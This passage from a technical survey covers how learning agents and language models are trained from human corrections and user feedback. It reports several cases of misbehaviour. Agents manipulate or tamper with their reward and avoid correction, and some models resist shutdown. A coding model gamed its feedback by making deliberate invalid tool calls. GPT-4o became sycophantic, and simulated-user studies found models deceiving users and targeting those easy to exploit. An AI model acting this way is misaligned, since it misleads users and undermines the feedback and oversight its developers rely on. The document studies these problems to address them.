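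Armstrong and colleagues tested this in a grid world where the mother's answer was the correct one. In the middle case, the agent asked the father because he was closer. It averaged 2.45 by the correct reward, compared with 5.0 for an agent that couldn't influence its reward. An agent that can influence its reward may also have a reason to avoid being corrected. When both parents were certain to say "doctor", the agent asked neither, remained formally undecided, and went for the banker's money, which it valued at 4.9 but which was worth −0.1 by the correct reward.

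The proposed remedy is to define the reward by what the person *would have said* if the agent had followed a fixed default policy, so that the agent's real behaviour can't change the answer. But designers must define the learning process precisely in advance, including what counts as asking and who counts as a parent. Armstrong and colleagues concede that a process people can modify while it runs "will almost certainly be riggable". Fixing the process in advance is a serious drawback for learning from corrections, since an owner who changes their mind about the rug expects the robot to change too.

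The danger is greatest for an agent that plans around its own future learning. Many of the methods in earlier sections train the policy on the current learned reward, without predicting how that reward will change. They can still skew their own data by accident, as happened when the robot stopped making a wrongly penalised move.

### Feedback the agent can corrupt

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, consider feedback that is correct when the person gives it but may change before the agent receives it. In their *corrupt-feedback* model, the person's true rating is $\delta(s,k)$ for action $k$ in state $s$, and the agent receives

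$$\tilde d = \delta(s,k) + c_{s'}$$

where $c_{s'}$ is an error that depends on the state the agent reaches next. Suppose the person rates action A at 1 and action B at 0, but taking B adds 5 to whatever rating arrives next. An agent that gets ratings only for the actions it takes receives 1 for A and 5 for B, and learns to prefer B.

In *decoupled approval*, the solution proposed by Uesato and colleagues, the agent draws two actions independently from the same policy. It carries out one, asks the person about the other, and learns only from the answer. If it takes B half the time, the error adds 2.5 on average to both ratings. A then averages 3.5 and B 2.5, so the agent correctly prefers A. Uesato and colleagues prove that, under this model, the average policy-gradient update is the same as with uncorrupted ratings.

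They tested the method in a simulated 3D world where agents collected apples and could disturb the objects that stored their feedback.

| What the agent learned from | Episodes with corrupted feedback | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards it could corrupt | 78% | 1.0 |
| Approval of the action it took | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Rewards it could not corrupt | 6% | 14.8 |

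Most of the improvement came from using approval. The agent maximises approval one step at a time, so it gains nothing by setting up later opportunities for corruption. A program supplied the approval, and training took about 100 million steps. The researchers also consider their model of corruption too simple for many real settings, because an action might raise its own rating in particular.

Corrections are hard to decouple from the agent's actions because a person interrupts what the agent is doing. Showing the person a planned movement first, as in the headset study, gives some of the protection that decoupling would, because a movement can't affect a judgement made before it happens.

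### Imitation and current systems

The results about Q-learning and Sarsa do not apply directly to methods that only imitate corrections, such as HG-DAgger, since these don't estimate future reward and so can't learn to protect it. Imitation may still be vulnerable to corrupted feedback. Uesato and colleagues' imitation agents did well when they could not corrupt the feedback and much worse when they could, although the researchers attribute the drop mostly to details of their simulation. They leave open what happens when an agent's behaviour influences the person it is learning from.

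The choice of next action in the update also matters for methods that combine corrections with reward, such as Teegavarapu and colleagues' Q-OIL. But the convergence proofs for Q-learning and Sarsa cover only values stored in tables, so they do not apply to the neural networks these methods use.

Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026), cited in *ShutdownMod* (2026), found that unfinished tasks led some leading language models to resist shutdown. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) gives a small model a choice between continuing and stopping, but cautions that choosing to continue does not show that the model is motivated by self-preservation. These tests examine models after training, so they can't show whether earlier interruptions caused the behaviour.

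*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends that developers build stop and override controls outside the agent's reasoning, where it can't tamper with them. People could then stop the agent regardless of what it had learned from earlier interruptions.

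## Corrections from users of language models

Users often correct language models. For example, someone asks a chatbot for a summary, gets a full page and types "no, shorter". Users' reactions can take several forms, and most contain less information than a push on a robot's arm.

| What the user does | What the developer can learn | Closest equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Edits the answer | What the user wanted instead | A correction |
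| Replies "no, shorter" | That the answer fell short, and how to change it | An intervention that describes an alternative |
| Rewrites the prompt | That the answer missed the point, or that the user changed their mind | Possibly an intervention |
| Clicks thumbs-down | That something was wrong | An intervention without an alternative |
| Does nothing | Very little, since the user may not have read the answer | Not silence, which requires somebody to be watching |

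Of the feedback users give, only an edit to the model's output is a full correction, because it supplies an alternative. A comment such as "No, shorter" comes close, since a language model can use it to write one.

Chatbot users, unlike a supervisor who watches every step, usually see only the finished answer and have no duty to judge it. They may end the chat whether the answer was good or bad. Users also write the prompts, so they largely determine which states the model encounters.

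Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, used a language model to classify user messages in WildChat, a collection of over a million conversations with ChatGPT. About 27% of messages opened a conversation and 40% made a new request. Another 27% repeated an earlier request with feedback, 5% repeated one without feedback, and just over 1% expressed praise. After the fifth turn, 83% of messages were attempts to get a better answer. Satisfied users tend to leave early, so the long conversations are mostly ones that went badly, and the 83% figure doesn't mean that answers get worse as conversations go on.

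Software also has trouble recognising feedback. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled 109 conversations by hand and then gave the same task to GPT-4o-mini, a small language model. The model found only 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none.

### Rewriting the answer the user complained about

Jin and colleagues call their approach Reinforcement Learning from Human Interaction. Its main version works as follows:

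1. A language model picks out replies in which the user tries again with feedback.
2. The model in training rewrites the earlier answer, using the reply as guidance.
3. A language model summarises the user's past conversations in a *persona*, which might note that the user likes statistics.
4. A reward model scores both answers in light of the persona. The software discards the pair if the rewrite scores lower, and a second filter removes other low-quality pairs.
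5. The model trains to prefer the rewrite to the original.

The last step uses *direct preference optimisation* (DPO). Its loss is like the one PPL used for simulated cars, except that it measures each probability against that of $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the model from before training. Let $x$ be the conversation, $p$ the persona, $y^+$ the rewrite and $y^-$ the original answer. The loss for one pair is

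$$-\ln \sigma\left(\beta \ln\frac{\pi(y^+ \mid x,p)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x,p)} - \beta \ln\frac{\pi(y^- \mid x,p)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x,p)}\right)$$

At the start, both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.69. Suppose training makes the rewrite 100 times as likely and the original a tenth as likely. With $\beta = 0.1$, the loss falls to 0.41.

A second version covers requests where the user gave no useful feedback on the answer. The model writes 64 answers, the reward model scores them using the persona, and the model trains to prefer the highest-scoring answer to the lowest-scoring one. Training on these requests can therefore use what the user said in other conversations.

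All the training used stored logs. WildChat's users were replying to ChatGPT, but Jin and colleagues replaced ChatGPT's answers with new ones from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model they were training. A user's request to add figures could therefore follow an answer that already had them.

To test the results, another language model played the part of each user and compared the new answers with ChatGPT's original ones.

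| Training | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|
| None | 32.5% |
| Rewrites made without seeing the user's reply | 46.3% |
| Rewards that ignore the persona | 47.9% |
| Rewrites guided by the user's reply | 52.0% |
| Rewards based on the persona | 51.3% |

Rewriting without the users' replies produced about 70% of the improvement, so the replies added only about six points. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a general test of instruction following, the replies made almost no difference (35.2% with them and 34.7% without). They seem to have taught the model mainly what these particular users wanted. Removing the filters had a larger effect, reducing the gain on the user-based test from 23.4 points to 2.5.

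Ten human judges also preferred the trained models to the original Llama model, in 73 to 74% of comparisons. In a separate test on mathematics, simulated users pointed out the faulty step in 10,000 wrong solutions without correcting it. After training, average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks rose from 26.5% to 31.8%, but the only comparison was with the untrained model, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the comments.

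### Comparing an answer with hindsight

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, don't have the model write a new answer. They show it the user's reply and measure how this changes the probability of each *token* (a word or part of a word) in the answer it already gave. For token $y_i$, conversation $x$ and reply $o$, the training signal is

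$$A_i = \ln\frac{\pi(y_i \mid x, o, y_{<i})}{\pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})}$$

where $y_{<i}$ stands for the tokens before it. In their example, a user asks whether water is wet and wants only YES or NO. The model answers "YES, water is wet", and the user complains. With made-up probabilities, the calculation might look like this:

| Token | Probability at first | Probability after seeing the complaint | Signal |
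|---|---|---|---|
| YES | 0.70 | 0.90 | +0.25 |
| The comma after it | 0.60 | 0.06 | −2.30 |

Training makes tokens with a positive signal more likely and those with a negative signal less likely, so the model learns to stop after "YES". The researchers call this *self-distillation* because the model that has seen the reply teaches the same model without it. The signals are close to zero if the user changes the subject, and there is no update if the user leaves, so a missing reply never counts as approval.

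A model learns little from this method if it can't identify its mistake even after the user points it out, because the probabilities hardly change.

The main tests again used stored logs. Kleine Buening and colleagues trained on 14,000 conversations from WildFeedback, a part of WildChat selected for signs of feedback, and on a random sample of WildChat of the same size. Older OpenAI models had written the answers. These are the results for Qwen3-8B, a model with eight billion parameters:

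| Benchmark | Before | Selected conversations | Random conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (general requests) | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
| IFEval (precise instructions) | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
| Arena-Hard (mathematics and coding) | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| Arena-Hard (creative writing) | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

The gains are modest, and they did not come from copying the logged answers. Training the smaller Qwen3-4B to imitate those answers lowered its AlpacaEval score from 37.9 to 18.9. Self-distillation instead raised the score to 46.1, although it made the model slightly worse at mathematics and coding.

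Kleine Buening and colleagues also tested learning after every reply, but only with simulated users. After 50 exchanges with a user who liked short, casual answers, the model beat its original version in over 85% of comparisons. When the user's taste reversed after 250 exchanges, the model soon adapted. The same language model played the user and judged the answers, which may have made the task easier. The researchers acknowledge that the method also can't distinguish a reasonable request from an attempt to train the model to misbehave.

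### What a reply should change

A complaint may contain little information about how to answer the original request. Liu and colleagues had a strong language model answer requests that had drawn complaints, once from scratch and once using the complaint. A reward model then compared the two answers. The answer that used the complaint won 48% of the time when the reward model could see the complaint, but only 19% when it saw just the original request. The users had probably asked for things in their complaints that were not in their first message. Using the content of complaints in training helped with short test questions but not with longer, more complex ones.

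In *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2026) divide each user's reply into separate comments and decide how far each should apply. Let $V(x)$ be the set of answers that fully satisfy request $x$, and $V(x;c)$ the set of those that also satisfy comment $c$.

| Type | Condition | Example | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix | $V(x;c) = V(x)$ | "Shorter", when the user had asked for 100 words and got 300 | The model's default behaviour |
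| Spec | $V(x;c)$ is a smaller set, but not empty | "Shorter", when the user had not mentioned length | Only answers where the same refinement seems to fit |
| Null | The comment is unclear, conflicting or unrelated | A request for a poem about something else | Nothing |

One add-on to the model learns from the fixes through self-distillation. Another checks whether each finished answer still lacks a refinement. A classifier labeled 19% of the comments in real conversations as fixes, 43% as refinements and 38% as neither. Only the fixes were a reason to change how the model answers everyone.

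With simulated feedback, this approach raised Qwen3-8B's average score on the MemoryBench benchmark from 49.2 to 55.9, while self-distillation from whole replies reached only 49.6. With real feedback, the gains on new requests from users were much smaller, at about one percentage point for the other model tested. A likely reason, according to Li and colleagues, is that real users gave usable feedback less often. Simulated users gave feedback that was relevant, identified a problem, and was specific and practical enough to act on in 97% of tasks, compared with 50% for real users. Experiments with simulated users, including the ones on learning after every reply, probably make learning from real people look easier than it is.

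### Training on live use

Programmers supply some of the best corrections because they have to make the code work. *Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes how Tencent collects these corrections from a tool that suggests code at the cursor. The tool saves the code before and after the cursor. When the programmer moves to another part of the file, whatever code is now between those two pieces becomes the target for the original request. A language model trims this code to the part needed at the time of the request, and further checks remove errors, passwords and malicious code. The suggestion model then learns to produce the resulting code, much as a robot learns by copying corrections.

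The model also has to learn when to suggest nothing. With 50,000 training examples, one empty example for every ten with code worked best. Too many empty examples made it offer suggestions too rarely.

Over five months of improvements to this process, the share of suggestions that Tencent's programmers accepted rose from 25.7% to 35.7%. Among outside users, whose edits were not in the training data, it rose from 25.0% to 37.6%. The share of all code within Tencent that came from the model also rose, from 35.2% to 38.3%, which suggests that the tool did not raise its acceptance rate just by limiting itself to safe suggestions. Accepted code is not necessarily good, and Dong and colleagues note that a programmer's final version may be a quick workaround, which the model would then learn as the right answer.

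The company behind the coding tool Cursor trains its Composer model on live use much faster. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, explains that the company turns users' reactions into rewards, updates the model, checks it on a set of tests and releases the new version. The cycle takes about five hours, so nearly all the feedback concerns the version in training. In A/B tests, which give different versions to different users, Composer's edits stayed in the code 2.3% more often and users sent 3.1% fewer dissatisfied replies. The paper gives no margins of error for these small changes.

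They also report two ways in which Composer learned to avoid bad feedback. The software discarded examples in which Composer made an invalid call to a tool, such as a command to read a file. Composer learned to make invalid calls in tasks it was likely to fail, which kept those failures out of the training data. It also learned to ask clarifying questions when an edit was risky, because it wasn't penalised for code it hadn't written. The team fixed the first problem by counting invalid calls as failures, and the second by changing the reward after noticing that Composer was making fewer edits. Both cases resemble the robot that stops making a wrongly penalised move, because the model's behaviour determined which feedback it received.

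### Who replies, and what they can see

The users who give feedback are not a random sample. Suppose 10% of users enjoy flattery and rate one answer in five, while the other 90% rate one in fifty. Out of every 1,000 answers, the first group rates 20 and the second rates 18. The 10% who enjoy flattery then supply more than half of the feedback, and collecting more of it the same way doesn't change the proportions.

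Jin and colleagues found that users want different things. In a sample of 5,000, about half preferred long, informative answers and 36% preferred short ones. Training on data from 1,268 users worked better than training on the same amount of data from ten users. But the researchers kept only users with enough history and meaningful feedback, so people who rarely comment had little influence on the result.

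The meaning of praise also depends on why people are using the model. Liu and colleagues found that the prompts that led to praise were the best written in WildChat, where people mostly wanted help with everyday tasks, but the worst written in LMSYS, a collection from a site where people go to test chatbots. Many of these LMSYS prompts came from users who were trying to get the model to break its safety rules and praised it when it did. Rewarding every praised answer would teach the model to break those rules more often.

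Even honest users can praise a bad answer if they can't check it. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) studied this with small models that worked by day and trained each night on the attempts that looked successful. The study covered 127 runs of up to a year, all with simulated users. In most runs, the model shopped in a simulated online store, where it began with a score of about 13 out of 100.

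| What selected the lessons | Average score on day 14 | Later score |
|---|---|---|
| The true outcome | 63.2 | 61 after a year |
| The model's own judgement | 27.0 | – |
| The model's own judgement, with the user's words | 23.1 | 5 after a year |
| A separate model that read users' reactions | 22.5 | – |
| A stricter version that waited for a clear verdict | 45.1 | 15 after 60 days |
| Nothing (no training) | 14.2 | – |

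The models that judged themselves improved for about a week and then declined. Three of the five that relied on a reader of users' reactions collapsed after the first night. The reader had mistaken polite remarks from shoppers who were giving up, such as "thanks for trying", for approval. The stricter reader mostly avoided this mistake, and four of its five runs were still close to the best possible result after two weeks. They then declined, although at least 90% of their lessons were correct. They had only about two lessons a day, but Kongsilp did not establish whether that caused the decline.

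In a second test, the agent handled customer requests about flights, shop orders and phone plans. The customers could see the conversation but not the database, so they often sincerely thanked the agent for a task it had got wrong. About 80% of the lessons were failures of this kind. The share of tasks completed by the larger of the two models fell from 23% to 4%.

Before training, the reader detected approval after 50% of successful shop orders and 6% of failed ones. If an agent completes 18% of orders, as the larger model did at first, about 65% of the detected approvals follow successful orders. If it completes only 5%, about 30% do. Detected approval therefore becomes less reliable as the agent gets worse, which can speed up its decline.

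Even when the larger model learned only from tasks it had really completed, its overall success rate fell from 23% to 13%. It had practised only airline tasks and shop orders, and nearly three quarters of the lessons came from airline tasks, which it completed more often. It improved on airline tasks but got worse at shop orders and at a third kind of task it had not practised. These models were all very small, and in the online store they mostly learned to complete a purchase at all, so models larger than these may not decline in the same way.

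### When the model learns to please

A model can also learn to win approval in ways that don't help the user. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a reward model trained on users' "Love" reactions to a chatbot's messages. Across ten updates to the chatbot, the reward model's predictions had a correlation of 0.95 with the rate of real reactions. But used alone, it would have favoured a positive tone, so the researchers recommend combining it with checks on accuracy, helpfulness and safety.

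In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, noticeably *sycophantic*, meaning that it tried too hard to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. OpenAI called this an early assessment, so it is uncertain how much the ratings contributed.

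OpenAI's tests before the release looked good, and users who tried the new version of GPT‑4o in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead. It completed the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday OpenAI could see the problem and changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It later promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a release, even when the A/B tests look good.

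The A/B tests could not have caught the problem because they measured much the same thing as the new reward, which was whether users liked the answers.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, had already shown in simulations that such training can go much further. They trained models over several rounds on ratings from simulated users, some of whom rewarded answers that were bad for them. The models learned to encourage harmful habits and to report that a failed booking had succeeded. They thus gained from their influence over the users who were teaching them. In one setting, only 2% of users were easy to exploit, and the model learned to recognise them from the conversation, exploit them, and treat everyone else properly. Average results would hardly reveal such behaviour, and standard tests for sycophancy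 and toxicity often failed to detect it.

| Remedy tested | Result |
|---|---|
| Making safety examples up to 75% of the training data | Little reduction in harm, but better scores on safety tests |
| Having another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data | Often less harm, but in the booking task the model learned to discourage users from booking instead of lying to them |
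| Using the removed conversations as examples of what not to do | No consistent advantage over removing them |

The researchers chose situations where they expected trouble, and no real users took part. Still, the 2% result doesn't depend on most people giving bad feedback. Williams and colleagues point out that paid raters are harder to exploit individually, because the model usually has no information about the person who will judge its answer.
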